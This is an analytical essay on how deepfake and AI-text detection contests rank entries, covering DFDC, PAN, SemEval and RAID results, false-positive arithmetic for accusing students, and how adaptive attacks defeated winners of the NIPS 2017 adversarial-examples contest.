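
*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* reports the five winners' log losses on the whole private set and on each half. Lower is better, and assigning every video a 0.5 probability of being fake scores about 0.693.

| Team | Public rank | Whole private set | Contest-made clips | Internet clips |
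|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

On the contest-made clips, the winners scored between 0.17 and 0.22, about the same as the public leader's score on the public set. New people and new distortions evidently made little difference on average, though these clips may have been slightly easier because they left out one forging method that the public set had included. On the internet clips, the same detectors scored between 0.66 and 0.70, close to constant guessing. NtechLab, the best of the five on contest-made clips, did slightly worse than guessing on the internet clips. Nearly all of the gap between the public and private results therefore came from the internet clips.

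Some smaller failures were hard to predict. The flower crown was the most difficult of the added objects even though it covers only part of the forehead, while the dog mask, which covers the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones. Blurring, rotation and mirroring caused little trouble, probably because teams routinely apply those changes to their own training clips.

### Why the winners' order nearly reversed

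The five winners finished in almost opposite orders on the two halves. On contest-made clips the order was NtechLab, WM, Eighteen Years Old, Seferbekov, The Medics. On internet clips it was Seferbekov, The Medics, WM, Eighteen Years Old, NtechLab. The rank correlation is −0.8, where −1 would be a complete reversal.

Choosing the teams by their combined score can by itself produce this reversal, in which the detectors best suited to the organisers' footage did worst on real material. The combined score is roughly the average of the scores on the two halves, and the top five averages lie within 0.01 of one another. When the average is nearly fixed, a team that scores higher on one half must score lower on the other. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence against contests than it appears.

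If NtechLab had matched Seferbekov's 0.66 on the internet clips, its combined score would have been about 0.415, and it would have won easily. A team with The Medics' score on contest-made clips and NtechLab's on internet clips would have scored about 0.46, outside the top ten. Too few teams did well on both halves to fill the top five, and none that did badly on both reached it, so it was made up of teams whose strength on one half offset their weakness on the other. Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox, and it can appear even when the two abilities are positively correlated across all teams.

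Across all entries, the organisers found a positive correlation between precision on contest-made clips and precision on internet clips. This supports the contest less than it seems to, because about 40% of the entries had a log loss worse than 0.69 and many were effectively random. Detectors that fail on both kinds of clip will produce a positive correlation regardless of how the good ones perform. A fairer check would take the hundred best teams on the public set, which contained no internet clips, and compare their scores on the two halves of the private set. The organisers' paper does not include this comparison, so it is unclear whether the leaders on the public set were also the most robust.

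### How much carried over to real deepfakes

The organisers argued, more hopefully than the log losses suggest, that a detector trained only on their clips could work on real deepfakes. The best AUC on the internet clips, 0.734, is fair support for that view. According to Meta, the winning teams had fine-tuned their main networks only on the contest's training clips, which showed paid participants. The result was progress, because detectors trained on earlier, smaller collections usually failed on real deepfakes.

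A detector can have an AUC of 0.734 and a log loss near that of guessing because log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. If a detector's scores follow bell curves and its probabilities are well calibrated, an AUC of 0.734 corresponds to a log loss of about 0.60. The winners' log loss was higher, so overconfidence probably explains some of their poor performance on internet clips. A user can correct overconfidence fairly easily, but only with labelled examples of the new material.

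An analyst could have got some use out of the winning detector. With the threshold set so high that it caught only a tenth of the fake internet clips, 98% of its flags were correct. To catch nine tenths, it had to flag so many genuine videos that only 54% of its flags were correct, and flagging everything would have given about 50% if half the internet clips were fake. (The organisers also calculated a weighted precision, which allows for how rare deepfakes are in ordinary traffic and was far lower.)

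### What the rules rewarded

None of the top entries used forensic methods, such as checking whether an image carries the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves. Meta suggests that such methods either did not help with the task or were not widely used by the entrants. The scoring may also have discouraged them, since they often give strong evidence about some videos and none about others.

A tool that gave certain, correct verdicts on 30% of clips and gave the rest a 50% probability of being fake would have a log loss of 0.7 × 0.693, or about 0.485. It would have ranked behind the tenth-placed team, which scored 0.451, even though it was never wrong. If it did equally well on internet clips alone, it would have beaten all five winners there by a wide margin. A newsroom might well prefer it, but a contest that scores one average over every clip gives teams little reason to build it.

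Deliberate attacks did not affect the result either, so a detector that was easy to trick kept its prize. After the ranking, researchers at universities in Oxford, Munich and Singapore tried to trick the winning detectors and presented ways to cause both false alarms and missed fakes. These tests were useful to run before releasing the code.

A dispute over data rights changed the winners. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* reports that Facebook faulted the top two teams in the preliminary standings for using outside data that the rules did not allow. The leading team, All Faces Are Real, had used faces from YouTube videos licensed for commercial use and a public set of Flickr portraits. Facebook asked the team for permission from the people shown, which the team could not get. The final table lists the team seventh.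 Seferbekov had asked during the contest whether YouTube videos were allowed and got no answer for three months.

Facebook had good reason to care about consent, having paid thousands of people for theirs. But the decision took the prize from a team for using data from the same kind of source as the half of the test on which the other teams did worst. That data may have improved the team's detector on internet clips, though this is hard to check because the published scores for the two halves cover only the final top five.

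### Fakes that people came across in 2024

The contest's fakes are now old, and detectors have changed a lot since. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested newer detectors on material that people had actually come across. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used largely by journalists and fact-checkers. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, drawn from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled it, partly by tracing items back to their original sources.

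Chandra and colleagues tested nine open-source detectors, three each for video, sound and images. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data their builders had used for testing, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection. The AUC of the best video detector, whose original test data included clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, fell from 0.96 to 0.63. Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for sound and 45% for images, although the scores in their table give only about 41% for video.

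These percentages understate the losses, because random guessing already scores an AUC of 0.5. One image detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.53, a 46% drop that eliminated about 94% of its advantage over guessing.

The collection is probably harder to classify than everyday material. People tend to send a checking service the items they cannot judge themselves, so obvious fakes and obviously genuine pictures are scarce. A newsroom's queue might be similar, though, because its staff don't need a detector for the easy cases either.

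When the researchers trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best video detector rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and the sound detectors reached about 0.9. This suggests that the original training data had been a large part of the problem. The image detectors improved much less, but that may have been due to how the researchers trained them. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) used better training settings to raise the accuracy of one of the simple methods to 81%, from the 63% reported in the original study. Always answering "fake" would have given 61%. Since the training and test images came from the same collection, these gains show what a detector can do with recent examples of the right kind, but not how long the improvement would last.

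Some failures remained after retraining. Video detectors were much less accurate when a clip mixed real and fake faces, because most are built for clips that are either wholly genuine or wholly fake. On clips with background music, which forgers often add anyway, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate, mainly because they missed more fakes.

Commercial detectors did better. The study covered 22 of them from seven companies, and the best AUCs were 0.79 for video, 0.93 for sound and 0.90 for images. None reached an accuracy of 90%. The score for sound is somewhat inflated, because the labellers sometimes relied on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake. For images, the simple method's 81% was only one percentage point below the best commercial accuracy, which suggests that the companies' advantage came largely from better training data. Contracts with the companies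 kept their names out of the results, so a newsroom can't use the results to choose a product.

### Have newer contests narrowed the gap?

Organisers now take more care to keep teams away from the final test. The NTIRE 2026 contest, for example, used a 24-hour test window and a private test set. AntInternational, the team with the best public AUC, fell from 0.9234 to 0.8691 on the private set and finished third. The winner, ShallowReal, fell only from 0.9218 to 0.9168.

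All seven teams with private scores had a lower AUC on the private set than on the public one, by 0.005 to 0.080. On 1,000 images, chance typically shifts an AUC near 0.9 by about 0.01, so the larger drops were real. The private images were probably harder, since every team's score fell. The ranking stayed the same except that AntInternational dropped two places. Hopf and colleagues reasonably take the stable ranking as a sign that no team had trained on the public test images.

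An average fall of about 0.04 is small compared with what happened in 2020, but the contest was also a milder test. Every image came from one existing collection of celebrity videos, and the organisers made all the fakes by swapping or animating faces. None of the fakes had been in circulation. The contest is good evidence that leading detectors can handle unfamiliar damage to familiar kinds of images, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform on the kinds of fakes people sent to TrueMedia.org.

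The SAFE challenge of 2025 tried to use clips closer to ordinary online video. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, a report by Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues on the website of the digital forensics organisation DFRWS, describes a contest that released no data. Over 90 days, twelve teams uploaded their programs, and the organisers ran them without an internet connection on 6,000 clips. The genuine clips came from 21 sources, including dashcams, lectures and wildlife cameras, and the fakes from 13 recent video generators. The public ranking used ten of the sources and six of the generators.

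The best detector had an AUC of 0.93 on unaltered clips, compared with 0.74 for an older detector that the organisers used as a baseline. The top five teams' average AUC was 0.94 for generators in the public set and 0.84 for those held back, a real but moderate loss. One team had trained on the output of a single generator, and its AUCs on the 13 generators in the test ranged from 0.62 to 0.99, a spread that an average would have hidden. Another team had AUCs of at least 0.90 on almost every kind of genuine video, but only 0.49 on dashcam footage.

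Ordinary processing hurt the detectors more. The organisers compressed, resized, blurred or captioned some of the clips, as people and websites routinely do, and the best AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Compression with H.264, a very common video format, alone lowered the top five teams' average from 0.88 to 0.77, and filming the clip off a screen lowered it to 0.62. Trapeznikov and colleagues add that none of the detectors could work at the false positive rates below 1% that a large website would need.

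SAFE is evidence against the claim that contests choose the wrong tools. The University of Naples team ranked first on both unaltered and processed clips, and the other leading teams kept nearly the same order. All the detectors were fragile, but a buyer who relied on the ranking for unaltered clips would still have picked the most robust one available.

A 2025 contest on forged identity documents had a different result. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, who describe it in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, gave teams pictures of invented identity cards, some with altered faces or text. They then tested the detectors on more of these cards and on a second set, which no team ever saw, of 20,000 images of real documents with forged versions they had made themselves. They scored both tests with F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found and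 is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Team | Final place | Invented cards | Real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1 | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Incode | 2 | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| AG | 3 | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 4 | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Hardik | 5 | 0.839 | 0.658 |
| Reagvis | 6 | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| Free baseline | – | 0.807 | 0.662 |

UAM-Biometrics had the best detector for real documents. On invented cards it did worse than the free program the organisers gave everyone, so a contest using only those cards would have rejected it. Real documents counted for 70% of the final score, and UAM-Biometrics still came fourth. It would have won if the invented cards had counted for less than about 18%.

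Berkson's paradox affects this table too, because a team with a low score on the cards could only appear in it by doing well on the documents. But it can't explain away the main result, which is that the winner was not the best detector for real documents. The organisers had the scores that showed this and could easily have chosen differently. Part of UAM-Biometrics's low score on the cards may have been due to the threshold, which the contest fixed at 0.5 for everyone. Korshunov and colleagues note that every team except Sunlight needed a different one to do well on the cards. A bank could adjust the threshold in an afternoon, but it could do less about the hardest forgeries, in which the organisers altered a single name or date on a real document, because no detector did better than chance on them.

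These contests measure the gap better than the early ones, and the best detectors now do fairly well on fakes from generators that were not in their training data. It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed, because the later contests did not use fakes collected from circulation, whereas half of the 2020 private set did. No contest has run the same test on such fakes in successive years.

### Detectors people can buy or use today

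Most evidence on deployed tools comes from sources other than contests. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) says that companies selling detectors support their claims with private tests, public datasets they chose themselves, or independent leaderboards. It argues that only the leaderboards let a buyer compare products on the same files under the same rules. This is true, although the argument also helps the company promote its own first place. *VendorBench-100* (2026), which compares named image detectors, reviews earlier tests on real-world material and calls the results "consistently discouraging".

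BitMind has published unusually detailed results for its own deepfake detector, which it builds from the winning entries of a continuous contest. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the April 2026 version on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos. It had an AUC of 0.822, against 0.79 for the best commercial detector in the original study. The comparison is a little unfair to the older product, which dates from December 2024, because its developers had 16 months less to train it on fakes from 2024.

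The AUC also does not show how the detector performs at a threshold a cautious user might choose. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 58% of the fake images and only 24% of the fake videos. Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that an independent audit of public detection tools, including theirs, also found that the tools missed many fakes in practice.

Many people will ask a chatbot instead of using a dedicated detector. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them could not identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

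Better detection scores would not show that a tool prevents deception. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) distinguishes between whether scores carry over to the material met in use and whether spotting synthetic media stops people from being deceived. A detector might correctly flag a cloned voice on a phone call after the victim has sent the money. None of the contests described here tested whether detection prevented deception.

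Even a detector that works well when purchased gets worse as new generators appear. Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of their image detector on the output of recent generators. The November 2025 version, which was not trained on images from any of them, had an AUC of 0.842. The January 2026 version had an AUC of 0.891 and the April version 0.902, partly because they were trained on other images from the same generators. The company benefits from this finding because it sells updates, but the finding is consistent with what happened to the open-source detectors in 2024. If a team wins a contest and then moves on, its users are left with a detector that has not been trained on newer generators.

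## From shared task to everyday use: detectors of AI-written text

A detector can be a poor tool even when the items it checks in everyday use resemble those in the contest. Contests often contain about as many fakes as genuine items. If fakes are rare in everyday use, as they may be, most of the people a detector flags can be innocent. Detectors of AI-written text illustrate this problem well because researchers have run many shared tasks for them and a wrong flag can get a student punished.

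### Rare fakes and false accusations

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. Its results on 10,000 essays depend on how many of them are AI-written.

| Share of essays that are AI-written | AI-written essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

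Precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the balanced test, 4,500 of the 4,600 flags are correct. At a university where 1% of essays are AI-written, the same detector raises 288 flags, and 198 of them are for students who did nothing wrong. Precision falls, even though the detector is just as accurate on each kind of essay, because it checks far fewer AI-written essays and almost twice as many written by students.

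Organisers can estimate this effect without collecting a more realistic test set. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* does it with a weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector correctly flags in the test, and FP is the number of genuine items it wrongly flags. The weight α corrects for genuine items making up a larger share in everyday use than in the test. If there are *x* genuine items for every fake in everyday use and *y* for every fake in the test, then α = *x*/*y*. When 1% of essays are AI-written, there are 99 human essays for each AI-written one. A balanced test has one human essay for each AI-written one, so α is 99. The formula then gives 4,500 / (4,500 + 99 × 100), or 31%, as in the table.

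The organisers of the deepfake challenge set α to 100 when they analysed the entries, and precision fell steeply. Even 100 was too low, since they suggest that deepfakes may be rarer than one in a million videos. At one in a million, a detector that catches 90% of fakes would need a false positive rate below one in a million for half its flags to be correct.

The organizers had a practical reason for ranking teams by log loss instead of weighted precision, which is noisy because it counts every false alarm a hundred times. A detector that catches 500 fakes has a weighted precision of 83% with one false alarm and 71% with two, so one chance error could decide a prize. Weighted precision also corrects only for prevalence. It assumes that the detector will catch the same share of fakes and wrongly flag the same share of genuine items in use as in the test, an assumption that often failed for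 deepfake detectors.

AI-written essays may be common. If 40% of essays are AI-written, the detector's precision is 97%. That helps the university, but an honest student still has a 2% risk of a false flag on each essay. If the errors were independent, an honest student who handed in 20 essays would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag.

### When accuracy puts the wrong detector ahead

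Low precision in everyday use affects every detector entered in a contest, so it alone doesn't show that the contest chose badly. The contest chooses badly when its scoring weighs missed AI-written text against false accusations differently from how the tool's users would.

Let *c* be the share of AI-written essays that a detector catches and *f* the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. If a fraction *p* of all essays are AI-written, then

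odds that a flag is correct = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *c*/*f*

The first factor is the same for every detector, so their order by precision depends only on *c*/*f*, and a balanced test can rank them correctly. But many contests rank by accuracy, which on a balanced test is (*c* + 1 − *f*)/2, so a false accusation lowers a team's score no more than a missed fake does.

*SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared task that ranked 125 teams on detecting AI-written text. The teams trained their detectors on encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit posts, scientific papers and peer reviews. The final test consisted of student essays, 18,000 by language models and 16,272 by people. Nobody had told the teams to expect essays, or that some would come from GPT-4, which was absent from the training data. Only 15 teams beat the organisers' baseline.

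Readers can use each team's published figures to calculate how many human essays its detector wrongly flagged, and what the detector's precision would be if 1% of essays were AI-written.

| Entry | Place | Accuracy | AI-written essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genaios | 1 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 4.4% | 18% |
| flash | 15 | 88.7% | 99.8% | 23.6% | 4% |
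| Baseline | – | 88.5% | 84.0% | 6.6% | 11% |
| IUCL | 63 | 75.0% | 98.3% | 50.9% | 2% |

The team called flash narrowly beat the baseline on accuracy but wrongly flagged more than three times as many human essays, so a university should prefer the baseline. The detector from the team in 63rd place, about the middle of the table, would have wrongly accused half of all honest students.

The ranking worked better at the top. Genaios had the highest precision of any official entry, so ranking by precision would have picked the same winner. Below it, ranking by accuracy put detectors that flagged nearly everything ahead of more careful ones. Many of the teams behind those detectors had probably set their thresholds on other kinds of writing, which received lower scores than student essays. A university could correct some of this with a few hundred essays it knows humans wrote, such as essays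 from before ChatGPT.

### The PAN contests

PAN, a long-running workshop series on text forensics, has held a shared task on AI-written text every year since 2024. In the first year, detectors received pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and had to pick the human one. The organisers found that this was too easy, and from 2025 they gave detectors one text at a time.

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 24 teams. The texts were mostly news articles, passages from nineteenth-century novels, and essays in which volunteers described their neighbourhoods. The organisers ranked teams by the average of five measures, including AUC and a modified accuracy that lets a detector decline to answer. They also published false positive rates but left them out of the ranking.

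The winner, Macko, had an average score of 0.989, wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of AI-written ones. If those rates held where 1% of texts were AI-written, about 62% of flagged texts would really be AI-written, a far higher share than for any entry in the SemEval task. The teams had no particular difficulty with texts from OpenAI's o1, which the organisers had kept out of the training data. Macko's detector missed 42% of texts reworded by a paraphrasing program, but that program often garbled its output, so few people would have handed in the result.

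Further down, another entry labelled every single human text as AI-written. It still averaged 0.870 and came 21st, ahead of a baseline that wrongly flagged 26% of human texts. The averaging partly explains this. The organisers scored each source of texts separately, and some sources contained only AI-written texts, on which a detector that flags everything can't go wrong. (The entry had an AUC of 0.864, so it did separate the two kinds of text fairly well. Its threshold was useless.)

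The 2026 contest had a similar weakness. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) reproduces the final table, which includes a baseline that ignores the texts. Its F1 of 0.856 and modified accuracy of 0.749 are what one would get by labelling every text AI-written when about three quarters of them are. One ranked team matched the baseline on all five measures. A reader who saw only the F1 column could easily mistake 0.856 for a respectable result.

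The PAN contests provide some of the best evidence that a contest winner can keep performing well. The organisers ran Macko's winning 2025 detector on the 2026 test texts, where it averaged 0.968. The new winner averaged 0.975, and only two of the new teams did clearly better than the old detector. Macko's detector would have finished near the top of the 2026 contest, so its 2025 win was evidently not just luck. But the same organisers built both tests, so the result is weaker evidence of how the detector would do on a university's essays.

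### Unfamiliar topics

In another PAN contest in 2026, teams had to decide whether a person or a language model had written the worked solution to a problem. All the training problems were mathematical, but 84% of the test came from business, finance and coding. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a classifier that scored 0.97 on familiar validation data and 0.69 on the test. The classifier had relied partly on a "Final Answer" heading that the model DeepSeek-R1 puts in its solutions, which was very common in the training data but never occurred in the test.

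Condrey added measures of vocabulary that should apply to any topic, but they raised the test score by only 0.009, compared with 0.172 for the validation score. He still won, with a score of 0.85, by relying mainly on two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He asked each model who had written a solution and used his own classifier only when they disagreed.

The second part of the contest, on recognising unsafe reasoning, shows that choosing a method by its score on familiar data can mislead. Condrey's best method on the validation data scored 0.83 there but 0.45 on the test, while a much simpler one scored 0.79 and 0.50. Anyone choosing between them by validation score would have picked the one that did worse on the test. The contest revealed this because the organisers tested on unfamiliar material, and its ranking favoured a method that carried over better.

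Thorat, who came second in the main 2026 contest, adjusted his detector's probabilities using a mixture of datasets, one of them PAN's own training data from 2025. The adjustment raised his contest average from 0.960 to 0.974, which lifted him from third place to second. He also tried it on twelve other test sets. It improved the average by 0.039 on PAN's 2025 validation data, but over the other eleven sets the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The adjustment was therefore of little use outside PAN, though it did no great harm and the detector was already strong without it.

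Even the adjusted detector's scores varied considerably between test sets. It averaged 0.995 on one set that resembled its training data, but only 0.829 on a set from Originality.ai, a company that sells detectors. Its AUC on the Originality.ai set was still 0.930, which suggests that a badly placed threshold caused much of the drop.

### What a shared task is for

The organisers of these contests can fairly reply that the results are not meant to guide buyers. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the workshop's goal as advancing the field through "objective and reproducible evaluation". An entry with a good method and a bad threshold is useful for that purpose, since the next team can keep the method and fix the threshold. PAN asks most teams to submit working software instead of a list of answers, and has collected more than 1,100 such programs since 2012.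 Having the software made it easy to rerun the 2025 winner a year later.

The reply holds as long as readers use the rankings as intended. But Wang and colleagues say their task is partly meant to reduce the misuse of language models, and a teacher who sees detectors ranked by accuracy will naturally assume that the top ones are safe to use.

Fixing the false positive rate serves both purposes better, and one recent task did this. Its data came from an earlier study by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, who tested twelve detectors at a time when many such tools claimed at least 99% accuracy. Altered text and unfamiliar models easily fooled them. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, then used the data for a three-month contest at COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. (Of its two sister tasks, one tested detectors on unfamiliar models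 and topics, and the other on academic essays.)

For each of eight kinds of writing, the organisers adjusted each detector's threshold until it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, so a team could no longer gain by flagging nearly everything. They then ranked teams by the share of AI-written texts they caught. Leidos, a defence contractor, caught 99.4%, and Pangram, a company that sells detectors, caught 99.3%. Both caught 97.7% when the test included texts with changes such as misspellings, synonyms and look-alike letters.

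A false-positive rate of 5% is still too high for accusing students. If 1% of essays were AI-written, only about 17% of Leidos's flags would be correct. A stricter limit would have needed more human texts. The test had only 200 human and 200 AI-written texts, so a limit of 0.5% would have depended on a single human text. The organisers also set the thresholds using the test's own human texts, while a university has to set its own threshold.

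The texts contained accidental clues too. All the AI-written recipes had numbered steps and none of the human ones did. When Dugan and colleagues removed the worst of these clues, the score of a detector they had trained fell from 92.7% to 89.7%. They warn that the contest did not measure performance on unfamiliar models, since every model in the test was also in the training data. They chose this deliberately, arguing reasonably that a commercial detector is mostly used on text from a few popular models, but the popular models change every few months.

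### Detectors in use

The best-known problems with text detectors have come from tools that did not start as contest entries. No contest had made OpenAI's classifier look more accurate than it was, for example. When OpenAI released it in January 2023, the company reported that it caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 5% of essays were AI-written, about 13% of its flags would have been correct. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

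Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to check for plagiarism, added an AI detector in April 2023 and claimed a false positive rate below 1%. Vanderbilt University switched it off that August. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Australian Catholic University dropped the tool in March 2025.

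Courts have looked at what evidence a school had besides a detector's result. In November 2024 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to raise the grade of a student whose project Turnitin had flagged. The school also had the document's revision history, which showed large pasted passages and less than an hour of work. In early 2026 a New York court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had punished after Turnitin flagged his essay.

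A simple calculation shows why it helps to ask for more evidence. Suppose a flag is correct 31% of the time, and a suspicious revision history is 20 times as common for AI-written essays as for human ones, whether or not the detector flags them. Then a flagged essay with such a history has about a 90% chance of being AI-written.

A flag from a second detector is weaker evidence than the first, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2025 PAN contest, they wrongly flagged an average of 15% of one group of 22 human texts. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this to two of the texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. Two texts out of 22 can't account for the whole 15%, but most of the detectors wrongly flagged both. Several tools may therefore flag a student whose writing resembles a treaty, while never flagging most students.

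Some commercial detectors now do much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without missing many more AI-written texts. If a detector has a 0.5% false positive rate and catches 95% of AI-written essays, 91% of the essays it flags are AI-written when 5% of all essays are, and 66% when 1% are.

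Pangram is also the only tool here with a clear link to a contest. The company published a technical report on its detector in February 2024, then retrained it for the COLING task on the examples it had found hardest. The detector placed near the top and later did best in an independent test, which counts against the claim that contests favour bad tools. But because it existed before the contest, its success doesn't show that contests produce good ones.

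Pangram had trained its detector on many datasets, languages and models, while Leidos used much simpler classifiers. In the same contest, they finished 0.1 percentage points apart on text from models that both teams knew in advance. A buyer could not have learned from that ranking whether one works better than the other on a new model.

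## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The essays and videos in the contests above stayed the same whatever the detectors did, but real opponents can respond. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and designs attacks against it. Almost all of these attacks may succeed, even if the defence stopped nearly everything in a contest.

### Average and worst case

Let *s*(*d*, *a*) be the share of attempts that defence *d* withstands when an opponent uses attack *a*. Contests usually run a fixed list of *n* attacks and rank the defences by

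average(*d*) = [*s*(*d*, *a*₁) + *s*(*d*, *a*₂) + … + *s*(*d*, *a*ₙ)] / *n*

An opponent who can choose will use whichever attack works best. Against them, the defence withstands only

worst(*d*) = min *s*(*d*, *a*), over every attack *a* that the opponent can afford

The second formula includes attacks that nobody has written yet. The attacks an opponent can carry out depend on their money, computing time and skill, and on how many times they can try before somebody notices.

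Here are two invented defences facing the same four attacks.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 98% | 97% | 95% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Defence Y | 60% | 75% | 70% | 75% | 70% | 60% |

X wins the contest by ten points. But an opponent who knows which defence they face will use attack 4 against X and get through 70% of the time, while the best they can do against Y is 40%.

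Suppose the organisers add a weak fifth attack that both defences always stop. The averages rise to 84% and 76%, but the minimums do not change. Adding a strong attack can lower a minimum but never raise it, so the minimum in any test is an upper limit on the true worst case. The average may be high mainly because many of the attacks were weak.

Even the minimum can overstate how well a defence works, because an opponent may try all four attacks on each target. X's failure rates add up to 80%, so at least a fifth of targets survive all four attacks, but Y's add up to 120%, so possibly none do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends counting this way, choosing the best attack separately for each image.

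### Who moves last

The same table shows why the order of moves matters. If the attacker has to commit first, their best choice is attack 4, the defender answers with Y, and Y withstands 75% of attempts. If the defender commits first, their best choice is still Y, but now the attacker answers with attack 1 and Y withstands only 60%. In general,

max over *d* of [min over *a* of *s*(*d*, *a*)] ≤ min over *a* of [max over *d* of *s*(*d*, *a*)]

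The left side is what the defender gets by moving first, and the right side is what they get by moving second, which is never worse.

In practice the defender nearly always moves first. A company installs a filter and leaves it running for months, and anyone can probe it in that time. The company can repair the filter, but attackers then study the repaired version.

When a contest's attacks and defences are due on the same day, attackers can't study the final defences, so they design attacks against defences in general. Such a contest can measure only a defence's average or minimum score against a fixed list of attacks. Making the contest longer would not help if attacks and defences were still due together. Attackers need time with the finished defence before scoring, and a weekend event is too short to include it.

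A high score against a fixed list of attacks may therefore mean that the defence has few weaknesses, or that it has many which those attacks fail to find. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between measured and true risk "obscurity". Running the same attacks on more images won't reveal this gap, but a better attack might.

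### The NIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest on this problem for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. It concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a program misclassify them. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that they chose a contest because researchers testing their own defence can easily miss the attack that would break it, whereas in a contest independent teams build the attacks and want to win. The organisers considered a contest less conclusive than a proof but much closer to real security than a builder's own test.

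Teams could enter programs that attacked image classifiers, programs that defended them, or both. After three optional practice rounds, submissions closed on 1 October 2017. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images and then ran 107 defences on the altered images. Attackers did not know which defence they would face and could not query it. They also had little computing time, at most 500 seconds per 100 images.

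The contest ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks that ran properly (145, judging by the published totals). Afterwards, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack it handled worst.

| Entry | Place | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
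| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

With 145 attacks, failing completely against one lowers a defence's score by less than 0.7 points. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, could have failed completely against four more attacks and still won. Moraes's entry had the highest minimum accuracy of all 107 entries and came 24th. If roughly one attack in six had been of the kind each defence handled worst, his entry would have been more accurate overall than TSAIL's.

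The contest's results thus already gave reason to doubt its winner. Kurakin and colleagues themselves point out the low minimums, which the ranking rule gave almost no weight. But Moraes's 53.6% is also only an upper limit, because nobody had designed an attack against his entry either.

### What the re-tests left standing

TSAIL's defence used a neural network to clean each image before classifying it. The team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), reports that they trained the cleaner on 14 kinds of attack. The second-placed team, iyswim, randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Within about six months of the deadline, three studies had tested one or both methods against attackers with full access to them.

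| Method | Re-test | Accuracy against earlier attacks | Accuracy against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's cleaner | Uesato and colleagues | 75% | 0% |
| iyswim's random resizing | Uesato and colleagues | 36% | about 1% |
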